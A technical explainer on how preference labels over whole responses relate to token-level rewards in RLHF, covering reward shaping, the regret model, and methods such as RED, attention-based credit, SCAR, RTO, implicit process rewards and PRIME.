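If $r$ and $r'$ only predict the same preferences, their totals may differ by a constant $c$ that is the same for every response to the prompt. The token-reward differences then sum to $c$ over a full response instead of zero. Subtracting $c$ from $\Phi$ everywhere makes the final potential zero and the prompt's potential $-c$, so the difference between $r$ and $r'$ is again a shaping term.

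The two-token example from the derivation of DPO has six token rewards and four totals. If we know the totals, two numbers are still free, the potentials after a first a and after a first b. If we know only the preferences, the potential of the prompt is also free. In general, preferences leave one free number for every unfinished response, including the empty one.

In that example the reward came at the end, with $\ln 6$ for aa, $\ln 2$ for ab and 0 for the other two responses. Giving $\ln 2$ for a first a, $\ln 3$ for a second a after it, and 0 elsewhere produces the same totals, since aa gets $\ln 2 + \ln 3 = \ln 6$ and ab gets $\ln 2$. The table adds a third reward, which subtracts a large amount at the first a and adds it back on the next token.

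| Token | Reward at the end | Reward spread out | First a punished | Log-ratio in all three cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, first | 0 | 0.693 | −5 | +0.470 |
| b, first | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.916 |
| a, after a | 1.792 | 1.099 | 6.792 | +0.405 |
| b, after a | 0.693 | 0 | 5.693 | −0.693 |
| a or b, after b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The log-ratios agree because changes in the state values offset the changes in the token rewards. When the reward is spread out, the first a earns $\ln 2$, and the value of the state after it falls by the same amount, from $\ln 4$ to $\ln 2$. All three rewards predict that annotators choose aa over ab 75% of the time, and all three have the same best policy. Comparisons of complete responses can't distinguish them, even though the first a earns a positive reward under one, a negative reward under another and zero under the third.

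*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves the corresponding results for decision processes in general. In its setting, people may also compare trajectories that begin in different states, so only one constant is left undetermined overall. Annotators of language models usually compare answers to the same prompt, which leaves a separate constant undetermined for each prompt.

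### What the totals determine

As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$, where $R(y)$ is the response's total reward. The total rewards therefore determine the token probabilities, and so the log-ratios, even if the totals are known only up to a constant for each prompt.

The best policy under the penalty also determines the token rewards up to shaping. Skalse and colleagues show this for a policy that maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, when transitions are deterministic. The penalised policy here is a variant with $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ added to the reward. Complete preference data and complete knowledge of the best policy therefore contain the same information about token rewards. Without the penalty, the best policy would contain less. For instance, lowering the reward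 of ab from $\ln 2$ to 0 would still leave aa as the best response, but under the penalty it changes how often the best policy produces ab.

Economists and researchers who infer rewards from expert behaviour have met the same ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that the ambiguity remains no matter how rich the data are, and gives two ways to remove it, which are to restrict the form of the reward or to fix the potential with a normalisation. The log-ratio amounts to a normalisation in which the soft value of every state is zero. Assigning the whole reward to the last token is another, and the preference labels provide no basis for choosing between them. *Se-DPO* (2026), a method that weights tokens by their log-ratios, accepts the ambiguity and treats the log-ratio as a practical convention that anyone can reproduce for a given policy and reference policy.

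The convention's drawback is that log-ratios depend on the reference policy and the penalty strength $\beta$ as well as on what annotators want. Suppose the reference policy followed a first a with a second one 90% of the time instead of 50%. The score of the second a would fall from 0.41 to 0.07, even though annotators' preferences had not changed, because the reference policy would already choose that token nearly as often as it should. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the scores of both tokens of aa approach zero and every worse choice scores below zero. As $\beta$ grows, each token's score approaches its advantage over the reference policy's average choice.

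Preferences over whole responses can reveal more about the token rewards if the reward function is restricted. If a sentence always earned the same reward whatever came before it, comparing an answer with the same answer minus its last sentence would isolate that sentence's reward. An arbitrary potential would break this restriction because it could give the sentence more reward in one context than in another. A neural reward model imposes a looser restriction by scoring similar text similarly, so any division of reward among tokens that it recovers depends on that assumption as well as on the labels.

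### Reward or regret?

An advantage may be more useful for training than the original reward. When the reward comes at the end, it doesn't favor *a* as the first token, but the advantage does, because it includes the reward that is likely to follow.

People may also judge this way. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading for the wall but has not hit it yet, and in the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher reward so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second. The researchers therefore proposed the regret model, which contrastive preference learning later adopted. In a grid-world delivery task, this model predicted human annotators' choices better than the sum of rewards did.

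Unlimited comparisons based on regret provably identify a reward with the right optimal policies, whereas comparisons based on summed reward sometimes do not. For example, comparisons of summed reward between equally long clips can't detect a constant added to the reward at every step, and that constant can turn a task of reaching a goal quickly into one of avoiding the goal for as long as possible. Comparisons of complete responses avoid this particular ambiguity because responses vary in length, so an extra point per token would show up as a preference for longer answers.

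If people choose by regret but developers fit summed rewards to those choices, the developers learn an approximate advantage and mistake it for a reward (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*). This mistake is harmless with the exact advantage. In the paper's setting, which has no penalty, the best action in each state scores zero and all others score less, so choosing the action with the highest immediate score is optimal.

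Mistaking a learned advantage for a reward can change performance when the advantage is estimated with error. In 75 of 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, using the learned advantage as a reward gave different performance from choosing the action with the highest advantage. In 73 of these, the direction of the difference matched a prediction based on loops, which are paths back to the same state. If a loop has a positive total score, the agent can circle forever. Text never returns to an earlier state, but a similar bias could still affect its length. If token scores are slightly too high on average, longer responses accumulate more of the error.

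We cannot tell from labels on complete answers to one prompt which of the two models annotators follow, because both predict the same labels. The distinction matters more in conversations. Knox and colleagues observe that developers of chat models train each reply to maximise its own score, as if the conversation ended there. This is short-sighted if the score measures immediate reward, but correct if annotators have already considered where the reply leads, because the score is then an advantage.

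This defence covers advantages but not values. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) constructs a process in which an agent must cross an unpleasant stepping stone to reach a valuable goal, after which it spends a long time in a neutral state. If the learned reward includes even a small share of the stepping stone's value, staying on the stone for ever can maximise that reward, although it is the worst possible behaviour under the true reward. An advantage avoids this by subtracting the value of the state that the agent leaves. In the two-token example, adding $V(s')$ to each token's reward without subtracting $V(s)$ would raise the probability that the first token is a from 80% to 94%. The damage is smaller than in the stepping-stone process because a response passes through each state only once.

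### Would comparing fragments help?

Comparisons of unfinished responses could reveal the token rewards, but only if annotators judge the fragments by reward. Skalse and colleagues show that comparing all possible fragments, including single steps and empty fragments, would then determine the reward of every possible step. In the two-token example, spreading the reward out would raise the predicted share of annotators who choose fragment a over b from 50% to 67%. If annotators judge by regret instead, the share stays at 80%, because shaping does not change advantages.

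*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes a model between these two, in which people add the reward so far to their own estimate of the reward to come. The paper argues that fitting this model to choices can separate people's goals from their beliefs, even when the beliefs are wrong. But choices between openings of answers to a single prompt still don't determine the token rewards, because moving some amount from the expected future reward to the reward already earned leaves the sum, and therefore the choices, unchanged.

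### Limits in practice

These results assume exact choice probabilities, which no dataset provides. Disagreement among annotators is informative because how often they disagree shows how far apart two responses' total rewards are. If every annotator always chose the better response, the labels would only rank the responses. Rewards of 10 for aa and 1 for ab would fit that ranking as well as $\ln 6$ and $\ln 2$ do, but the best policy would then write aa more than 99.9% of the time instead of 60%.

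Missing comparisons leave more of the reward undetermined. Suppose annotators compare aa with ab, and ba with bb, but never compare a response that starts with a to one that starts with b. The data then determine only the second token's probabilities, however many labels the annotators give. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related result for demonstrations, which allow the reward to change by shaping and also to change freely wherever the demonstrated policy never goes.

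The preference model may also be wrong. If annotators click at random on 10% of pairs and follow the Bradley–Terry model on the rest, comparing aa directly with ba implies a gap of 1.53 between their totals, but adding the gaps from aa to ab and from ab to ba gives 1.59. No set of totals fits all three comparisons, so the fitted rewards depend on which pairs the dataset contains. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real data are unlikely to satisfy such models perfectly.

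Even correct totals may provide little information about the quality of individual steps. If a proof scores 1 when every step is valid and 0 otherwise, a proof with one mistake gets the same score as a proof with ten. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) proves that, for objectives of this kind, a learner with a fixed dataset may need on the order of $2^H$ labelled trajectories, where $H$ is the number of steps. For 20 steps, that is about a million. One can still write the proof's score as a sum of token rewards, for example by assigning the whole score to the last token, but those rewards don't measure whether each step is valid. After a mistake that the proof cannot repair, every later step has an advantage of zero, whether or not it is valid.

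In the framework of Skalse and colleagues, such ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every reward that fits the data leads to the same answer. Computing the best policy for the same prompts meets this condition, but finding the token at fault does not. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) also warns that a recovered reward may fail in a later application if it differs from the intended one.

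### Is there a true token reward?

In a simulation, there is a true token reward because the experimenter specifies it. For human judgments, whether there is one depends on whether people can assess the parts separately. A chemist can check each sentence about atmospheric gases on its own, so scores of 1, 1 and −1 describe something real, even if comparing two whole answers doesn't reveal it. But the set-up of a joke may be worthless without its punchline, and a reader who laughs at the whole joke need not have any view on how to divide the credit. In that case, there is no hidden token reward for better data to uncover, although the advantage of each token is still well defined for a given $\beta$ and reference policy.

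Asking people to judge the parts of a response doesn't fully settle what the token rewards should be, because their answers depend on the question. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, trained people to compare clips by either summed reward or regret, and their choices came to follow the model they had been taught. In some settings, changing only the wording of the question also affected their choices. Someone who labels the steps of a solution could likewise be judging whether each step is correct or whether it brings the answer closer. A low recovered score for a correct step isn't necessarily an error, because the labeler may have marked it down for making no progress toward the answer.

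## How can a reward model's single score be divided among tokens?

A developer who has trained a reward model on whole responses can divide its score into token rewards without collecting more labels. Preference labels don't determine how to divide the score, so the developer needs another basis, and the reward model itself is the obvious one. Besides its final score, it can provide scores for unfinished text, attention weights, and the change in the score when part of the response changes. Researchers have built reward redistribution methods on each of these.

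Suppose the policy answers the question about the three most common gases with "nitrogen oxygen and argon", one token per word. The reward model gives this answer a score of 2.0. With a terminal reward, "argon" receives all of it and the other three tokens receive nothing. (The penalty for leaving the reference policy comes on top, and none of these methods changes it.)

### Return decomposition

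The idea of dividing a late reward comes from general reinforcement learning. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) studied games and other tasks in which the reward arrives long after the actions that led to it. It trains a recurrent neural network to predict, at every step of an episode, the total reward at the end. Each action receives the change in that prediction as its reward, so a move that raises the prediction from 40 points to 60 receives 20. A correction at the end adds any difference between the last prediction and the true total, so the rewards always sum to the true total.

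They call a split optimal if, after any action, the expected sum of all later rewards is zero. They prove that this requires each step's expected reward to equal the change in the Q-function of the policy being trained. When text is rewarded only at the end, that change is the token's advantage under this policy (the first token also receives the value of the prompt). A learner could then judge each token by its immediate reward, without predicting the rest of the response. A suboptimal split slows learning but doesn't change the best policy, because each episode's total reward stays the same.

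Later methods divide the total reward differently. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) lists one that gives every step an equal share and another that fits step rewards by least squares so that their sum matches the total. A third fits the rewards of random subsets of steps to the total, which reduces computation.

RUDDER trains its network to predict an episode's total reward before the episode is finished. Most methods for language models instead reuse a reward model trained to compare finished responses, and this causes several of their weaknesses.

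### Scoring every prefix

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, pay each token the change in the reward model's score when that token arrives:

$$r_t = r_\phi(x, y_{\le t}) - r_\phi(x, y_{\le t-1}),$$

where $y_{\le t}$ is the response up to and including token $t$. Suppose the four prefixes of the example score 0.2, 1.0, 0.4 and 2.0, and the prompt alone scores 0. The token rewards are then 0.2, 0.8, −0.6 and 1.6, which add up to 2.0.

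RED adds little computation because scoring a full response already produces an internal representation at every token. The reward model's small output layer, the score head, normally converts only the last token's representation into a number. RED applies the same head to the earlier tokens' representations too. According to the RED paper, the method trains nothing new, although Zhang's survey describes it as fitting a separate linear probe to these representations.

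If the prompt alone does not score zero, the token rewards add up to the response's score minus the prompt's. This is harmless because the same amount is subtracted from every response to that prompt. Adding a constant to all of the reward model's scores changes neither their fit to the preference labels nor RED's token rewards.

RED's reward is an ordinary function of state and action, because the state in the token-level decision process contains all earlier tokens. Li and colleagues nonetheless describe the rewards as non-Markovian, meaning that they depend on more than the current state. RED's reward equals the terminal reward plus potential-based shaping, with the score of an unfinished response as the potential. The exact advantages therefore stay the same, and RED can help only by making them easier to estimate.

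This limits the effect of the −0.6 for "and". A learner that sums all rewards from a token onward credits "and" with −0.6 + 1.6 = 1.0 before subtracting its baseline. PPO usually gives distant rewards less weight and uses its value model's predictions to compensate, so the split matters most while those predictions are poor.

The −0.6 also shows the method's main weakness, which is that it can penalize a word that has nothing wrong with it. The reward model might score "nitrogen oxygen" as a short, correct list and "nitrogen oxygen and" as an unfinished sentence. Suppose that the policy always writes "and" at this point, then writes "argon" nine times out of ten and otherwise a wrong gas that brings the score to 0. The expected final score is 1.8 both before and after "and". By RUDDER's standard, "and" should therefore earn 0 and "argon" 0.2, instead of −0.6 and 1.6.

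Reward-model training does nothing to prevent such errors. The Bradley–Terry loss involves only the scores of complete responses, so it doesn't push a prefix's score towards the expected score of the finished response. A fixed reward model also can't be right for every policy, because the expected score depends on which policy generates the rest of the response. An error in one prefix score changes the rewards of the current token and the next by equal and opposite amounts, so both rewards are wrong even though the total is unaffected.

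### Sharing in proportion to attention

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid prefix scores. Their method, Attention Based Credit, uses the reward model's attention weights. In each layer of a transformer, every position collects information from other positions as a weighted average, and the attention weights are the weights in that average. They are never negative. The score comes from the last position, so the method takes that position's weights in the final layer, averages them over the layer's attention heads (parallel sets of weights), and rescales them to sum to one over the response. Token $t$, with weight $\alpha_t$, then receives

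$$r_t = \alpha_t\, r_\phi(x,y).$$

The reward model already computes these weights when it scores the response, so the method needs almost no extra computation. Suppose the weights in the example are 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3.

| Token | Prefix score | Reward from prefix scores | Attention weight | Reward from attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nitrogen | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| oxygen | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
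| and | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| argon | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Total | | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Attention gives every token a reward with the same sign as the whole score, so it can't penalise a token in a response with a positive score or reward one in a response with a negative score. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that a response with both good and bad parts tends to score near zero, which limits the error. However, the zero point of a Bradley–Terry reward model is arbitrary. If every score were 10 higher, "and" would receive 2.4 instead of 0.4, and the token rewards in a response that scored −2.0 would all change from negative to positive.

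A large attention weight also does not necessarily mean a large influence on the score. The weight measures how much the last position draws on another position, but the information it draws may have no effect on the score or may lower it. By the final layer, each position also carries information from earlier tokens, so a full stop can hold a summary of the sentence before it. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows a generated film review in which Attention Based Credit assigns much of the reward to the final full stop and almost none to important earlier words.

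The reward model and the policy must also split text into the same tokens, or the weights will not correspond to the policy's actions. Developers often use a ready-made reward model, which may split text differently.

### Removing parts of the response

Another way to measure a part's contribution is to remove it and score what remains. The result depends on what else is present. If two sentences make the same correct point and either alone is enough for a score of 2.0, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, so neither appears to have contributed. RED would give the whole 2.0 to whichever came first.

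Cao and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players here are the units of the response, which can be tokens, phrases or sentences. Imagine adding the units one at a time in a random order and recording how much each raises the score when it arrives. A unit's Shapley value is its average increase over all possible orders. With $n$ units, and $v(S)$ for the score of a set of units $S$, it is

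$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in $S$ come before unit $i$. The values add up to the full score, a unit that never changes the score gets zero, and two units that contribute equally to every set get equal values. The two redundant sentences would each get 1.0.

The example can be divided into two units, "nitrogen oxygen" and "and argon". If "nitrogen oxygen" scores 1.0 alone, "and argon" scores 0.4 alone, and together they score 2.0, then "nitrogen oxygen" raises the score by 1.0 when it is added first and by 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.6 when it is added second. Its Shapley value is the average, 1.3. "And argon" raises the score by 0.4 or 1.0, so its value is 0.7. RED, which uses prefix scores, would give each unit 1.0 because it considers only the order in which the words appear.

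SCAR assigns each unit's value to its last token. Unlike attention weights, Shapley values can be negative in a good response. In the film review, SCAR gave "moving" a reward of 4.0, while "disturbing" and "sit" in "disturbing to sit through" received −0.5 and −1.8.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a score for every subset of a response's units. A response with $n$ units has $2^n$ subsets, so 20 units would need about a million scores. Cao and colleagues reduce this number in two ways. They use larger units for longer responses, either phrases found by a grammatical parser or whole sentences. They also replace the Shapley value with the Owen value, which puts the units in groups and varies only one group's units at a time, including or excluding every other group as a whole. With four groups of five units, this leaves 976 subsets. SCAR nests groups inside larger groups, so the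 number grows with the square of $n$ rather than exponentially. Even so, in a summarisation test, SCAR gained less reward per GPU-hour than Attention Based Credit when its units were single tokens, but more when they were phrases.

Scoring incomplete responses is again a problem. Cao and colleagues write that $v(S)$ would ideally be the expected score when the units in $S$ stay fixed and the current policy fills in the others. That would require generating many texts for each subset, so they replace the missing units with blanks. The reward model then has to score texts with blanks in them, which are even less like its training data than unfinished sentences.

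SCAR also sets the score of an empty response to zero, whatever the reward model would output. If every other score is too high by the same constant, SCAR divides that constant equally among the units.

The method helps little when the score comes from a program that checks only the final answer, as is common in mathematics. A subset scores 1 if it contains the correct answer and 0 otherwise, so the unit with the answer receives the full reward and the reasoning that led to it receives nothing.

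### Sentences first, then tokens

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, argue that single tokens are too small a unit for dividing a noisy score. People judge whether a claim is correct or a refusal is appropriate, and a word like "sit" has little value on its own. Their method therefore divides the score among sentences first.

The method measures a sentence's influence by deleting one word and recording how the score and the sentence's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, change. It runs up to three such tests per sentence, so a ten-sentence response needs at most 30 extra scores. A regression combines the results into an influence vector $v_i$, the direction in which changes to the sentence's meaning raise the score. Deleting one word leaves the text almost complete, so the text is closer to the reward model's training data than prefixes or text with blanks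 would be.

A formula from bargaining theory converts the influence vectors into shares. It looks for positive numbers $b_i$ that satisfy

$$u_i = \sum_j (v_i \cdot v_j)\, b_j = \frac{1}{b_i},$$

and gives sentence $i$ the fraction $u_i / \sum_j u_j$ of the score. Chen and colleagues chose this rule because it gives a smooth division of a fixed total and keeps one sentence from crowding out the others. They note that other rules with similar properties would also do.

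If the influence vectors are at right angles to each other, the solution for $u_i$ is the length of $v_i$. Two sentences with influence vectors of length 3 and 1 would then receive 1.5 and 0.5 of a score of 2.0. But because length has no sign, a false sentence whose words lower the score can receive as large a positive share as a true sentence whose words raise it. Three tests are also very few for estimating a vector that typically has thousands of entries.

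Within each sentence, a small network assigns each token a positive number, and the token's share is its number divided by the sentence's total. (This is the mean of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over proportions.) The network has no token labels to learn from and trains along with the policy. In practice the method doesn't pay out token rewards but multiplies the advantage $A$ of the whole response:

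$$A_t = A\left[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{w_t}{\bar w}\right)\right].$$

Here $w_t$ is the token's share of the response, $\bar w$ is the average share, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment, and the clip function limits extreme values. A token with three times the average share, a clip limit of 2 and $\lambda = 0.5$ would receive an advantage of $1.5A$. As with attention, the updates for all tokens in a response have the same direction and differ only in size.

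### Using the reward model's gradients

*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also adjusts the size of each token's update. It starts from GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several responses to a prompt and compares each response's score with the group's average. Standard GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage $A$.

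The reward model represents each token by an embedding. One backward pass through the model finds, for every position, the direction in which a small change to the embedding would raise the score fastest. From this gradient, the method estimates how the score would change if any other token in the vocabulary stood in that position and the rest of the response stayed the same. Let $C_t(b)$ be the estimate for token $b$, measured relative to the average over the policy's own choices, and let $p_t(b)$ be the probability that the policy gives to $b$. The credit of the sampled token $a_t$ is

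$$d_t = \sum_b \big(\mathbf{1}[b = a_t] - p_t(b)\big)\,\frac{p_t(b)\,C_t(b)}{\sigma},$$

where $\mathbf{1}[b = a_t]$ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for every other, and $\sigma$ is the scale that GRPO uses to standardise scores. The credit estimates how fast the score would rise if training made the sampled token more likely.

Suppose one of two candidate tokens adds 2 points more than the other, and $\sigma = 1$. If the policy picks each token half the time, $d_t$ is 0.5 for the better token and −0.5 for the worse one. If the policy already picks the better token 99% of the time, its $d_t$ is only about 0.0004, because there is almost nothing left to gain. Prefix scores and attention weights come from the reward model alone, so they don't depend on how likely the policy already is to pick a token.

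The method then multiplies each token's advantage by a weight,

$$w_t = H\, \frac{e^{A d_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{A d_k/\tau}},$$

where $H$ is the number of tokens and $\tau$ controls how concentrated the weights are. For a two-token response with credits 0.5 and 0, $A = 1$ and $\tau = 1$, the weights are 1.24 and 0.76. If $A = -1$, they swap, so training suppresses the helpful token less. The average weight is always 1. In the main experiments, Hu and colleagues also standardised the credits within each response and kept every weight between 1/4 and 4. The method added 5.7–9.1% to total GPU time.

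They show training examples in which the weights look sensible. In a good response that corrected "Greek Empire" to "Ancient Greece", the word "accurately" received a very high weight. In a poor response that guessed a search engine without enough clues, "Google" received a high weight, so training suppressed it more. These four selected excerpts illustrate the method but are not enough to establish its accuracy.

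A gradient describes the effect of small changes, but replacing a word is a large change. Partly for this reason, Arjona-Medina and colleagues rejected gradient-based sensitivity analysis for RUDDER, since it can miss how much an action contributed. The estimate also keeps all later words fixed. If "carbon" replaces "argon", the answer still lacks "dioxide", which the policy would have written after "carbon". Because the method compares candidates across the whole vocabulary, the policy and the reward model must have matching token lists.

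### Credit that depends on later tokens

RED gives "nitrogen" a reward of 0.2 however the answer ends, but rewards based on attention or Shapley values depend on the ending. If the last word had been wrong and the score had fallen to 0, the attention method would have given "nitrogen" a reward of 0, although the state and the action were the same. A Shapley value depends on the ending because it compares sets that include later units.

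Chan et al. and Cao et al. use potential-based shaping to argue that their rewards preserve the best policy. Shaping requires a potential that depends only on the current state, but the potential for attention-based rewards includes the score of the finished response. Chan et al.'s proof treats the rest of the response as fixed by the current state, which is true if the model always writes its most likely next token but not if it samples. The best policy is still preserved because, by RUDDER's first theorem, it is enough that every response keeps its total reward. Common training algorithms can nevertheless produce biased updates from such rewards, because they assume that a later token cannot change a reward already given.

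RUDDER divides the forecast using differences between successive predictions. Two alternatives, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, trace the final prediction back to the inputs and so use information from later steps. The paper favors differences because the alternatives can make the reward for the same action vary widely.

Equal totals don't protect S2T-RLHF or the gradient method in this way, because both rescale advantages rather than divide a reward. Hu and colleagues instead prove a local result, that to a first approximation their weights raise the predicted score at least as much as equal weights do. The proof assumes the policy's outputs at different positions can be adjusted independently, but in a real network an update for one token also affects the others.

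### Why the methods keep some terminal reward

Attention Based Credit, RED and SCAR can all mix their token rewards with the original terminal reward:

$$r_t^{\text{mix}} = w\, r_t + (1-w)\, r_\phi(x,y)\,\mathbf{1}[t = H],$$

where the last factor is 1 at the final token and 0 elsewhere. At $w = 0$ this is ordinary training with a terminal reward, and at $w = 1$ the token rewards replace it completely. With $w = 0.5$, RED's rewards for the four tokens become 0.1, 0.4, −0.3 and 1.8.

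The total is still 2.0, but the undeserved penalty for "and" is half as large. Mixing limits the harm from a bad split, but it also weakens a good one. It also avoids doubling every response's total, which would happen if the token rewards were added to the terminal reward, as in Chan and colleagues' first formula. Doubling the total would halve the relative weight of the penalty for leaving the reference policy.

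S2T-RLHF mixes advantages instead of rewards, for a similar reason: extreme token weights can make the updates erratic. Theory does not give the best value of $w$, so developers have to choose it by experiment. Li and colleagues found that $w = 1$ usually worked well for RED, but that a lower value sometimes made training more stable.

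## How are token scores learned from whole-response labels for reinforcement learning?

A developer can train a scoring model (a scorer) to output token or step scores directly, instead of dividing the score of a finished reward model. The labels still cover only whole responses, so the training loss combines the token or step scores into a total and fits that total to the labels. Reinforcement learning then uses the separate scores as the policy's rewards. The simplest way to get a scorer is to reuse DPO.

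### Reinforced Token Optimization

Zhong and colleagues call their method Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO). It works as follows:

1. Train a DPO model $\pi_{\text{dpo}}$ on preference pairs and freeze it.
2. Start the policy $\pi$ at the reference policy. In each round, take a batch of prompts from the dataset and let $\pi$ write a new response to each.
3. Give every token the reward below and update $\pi$ with PPO.

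$$r_t = \beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} + \beta_3\, r_\phi(x,y)\,\mathbf{1}[t = H]$$

The first term is the DPO model's score for the token, the second is the usual penalty for diverging from the reference policy, and the third is a terminal reward from an ordinary reward model. Zhong and colleagues set $\beta_3$ to 1, choose $\beta_2$ as in ordinary PPO and keep $\beta_1$ small so that the DPO scores don't dominate. Their reward model has 1 billion parameters and the policy has 8 billion, so the extra model adds little overhead.

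In theory the terminal reward looks redundant, because the log-ratios of the best policy already add up to the total reward minus a constant for the prompt. Without it, however, PPO would have little to learn. If $\beta_1 = \beta_2$, the reference policy cancels and the remaining reward is $\beta_1 \log(\pi_{\text{dpo}}/\pi)$. The policy maximises this by matching the DPO model exactly, so PPO would only copy a model that the developer already has. For other weights, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

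$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta_1/\beta_2}.$$

Setting $\beta_1$ larger than $\beta_2$ exaggerates what DPO learned. In the two-token example, setting $\beta_1 = 2\beta_2$ would raise the probability of aa from 60% to 86%.

Zhong and colleagues say the terminal reward is useful in practice because it keeps responses from becoming extremely long or extremely short. The formula suggests one source of this drift. Suppose two tokens are equally likely under the reference policy, and the DPO model picks the better one 80% of the time. With $\beta_1 = 2\beta_2$, the squared probability ratios average $0.5 \times 1.6^2 + 0.5 \times 0.4^2 = 1.36$. Each further such choice multiplies the odds of continuing rather than stopping by 1.36, so ten of them multiply the odds by about 22. With $\beta_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\beta_2$, ten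 choices multiply the odds by 0.59, which favours stopping early. The odds stay the same only when the two weights are equal. A reward model that scores the finished response can penalise it for being padded or cut short.

One variant subtracts the sum of the DPO scores at the last token, so each response's total reward equals the reward model's score and the DPO scores act only as potential-based shaping. This variant trained about as well as the full method, so the DPO model seems to help mainly by making the reward arrive earlier.

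The paper's guarantee covers a version of the algorithm that fits a linear token reward to the preference pairs, lowers the reward wherever the data are sparse, and computes the exact best policy. The guarantee does not cover the practical version, which doesn't lower the reward in this way and so has no comparable safeguard against high DPO scores for tokens that the pairs barely cover.

### Implicit process rewards

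A scorer in log-ratio form doesn't need preference pairs. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, train one on labels that record only whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. With $l = 1$ for a correct solution and $l = 0$ for a wrong one, their cross-entropy loss is

$$-\,l \log \sigma\big(m_\theta(y)\big) - (1-l)\log\big(1 - \sigma(m_\theta(y))\big),$$

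where $m_\theta(y)$ is the log-ratio of the whole response, as in DPO. To score an unfinished solution, they add up the token log-ratios so far:

$$q_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid s_i)}.$$

A step's score is the increase in $q$ from the start of the step to its end. The researchers call this an implicit process reward because training on outcome labels alone produces the process reward model.

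They prove that the partial sum is a kind of forecast:

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{m_\theta(y)/\beta} \,\big|\, y_{\le t}\big].$$

The quantity inside the expectation is the scorer's probability for the complete response divided by the reference policy's. The part of this ratio that comes from the continuation averages to 1 over everything the reference policy might write next, because the scorer's probabilities sum to 1. This leaves only the ratio for the text so far, and $q_t$ is $\beta$ times the logarithm of that ratio.

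This identity holds for any pair of language models, whatever the loss, and even before training. It is more general than the earlier DPO result, which concerned the best policy for a given reward. But its guarantee is weaker, because the partial sums predict the score the finished response will get, which may not reflect whether the answer is correct. For example, if the scorer has learned to favour neat formatting, the partial sums predict how neatly the response will be formatted.

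Yuan and colleagues also prove that $q_t$ lies between the average and the highest final score among the possible continuations. Automatic methods for labelling steps estimate similar quantities by sampling several continuations from each step and recording either the share that reach the correct answer or whether any does. The researchers argue that the share tends to underestimate a step and the any-success rule tends to overestimate it, so a value in between could be more accurate. This is plausible, but the bounds don't establish it because they concern the scorer's scores rather than true correctness. Implicit process rewards more clearly save computation, since they need no extra continuations, whereas sampling eight per step for a ten-step solution requires 80.

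Cross-entropy can use every labelled solution, even if a problem has only one. DPO needs a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, so it can't use problems that the model always solves or always fails.

But the value of the prompt cancels when comparing a pair of responses, and it doesn't cancel in the cross-entropy loss on single labels. The log-ratio can't simply include this value, because the average of $e^{m_\theta(y)/\beta}$ over the reference policy's responses must be 1 for every prompt. If the reference policy solves a problem half the time, the scorer can make correct solutions at most twice as likely overall, so their average score cannot exceed $\beta \log 2$. At the paper's $\beta$ of 0.05, this limit is 0.035, which the sigmoid function converts to a 51% chance of being correct. The scorer may exceed the limit on solutions in its training set, but across all solutions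 its scores can only rank them.

### PRIME: updating the scorer during training

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that uses such a scorer and keeps training it alongside the policy. The policy, the scorer and the reference policy all start as the same model. In each round, the policy generates four responses to each of 256 prompts. A program labels each response by checking the final answer or, for code, by counting the tests the code passes. PRIME then drops prompts that were too easy or too hard, computes the token log-ratios, updates the scorer on the new labels with the cross-entropy loss, and updates the policy.

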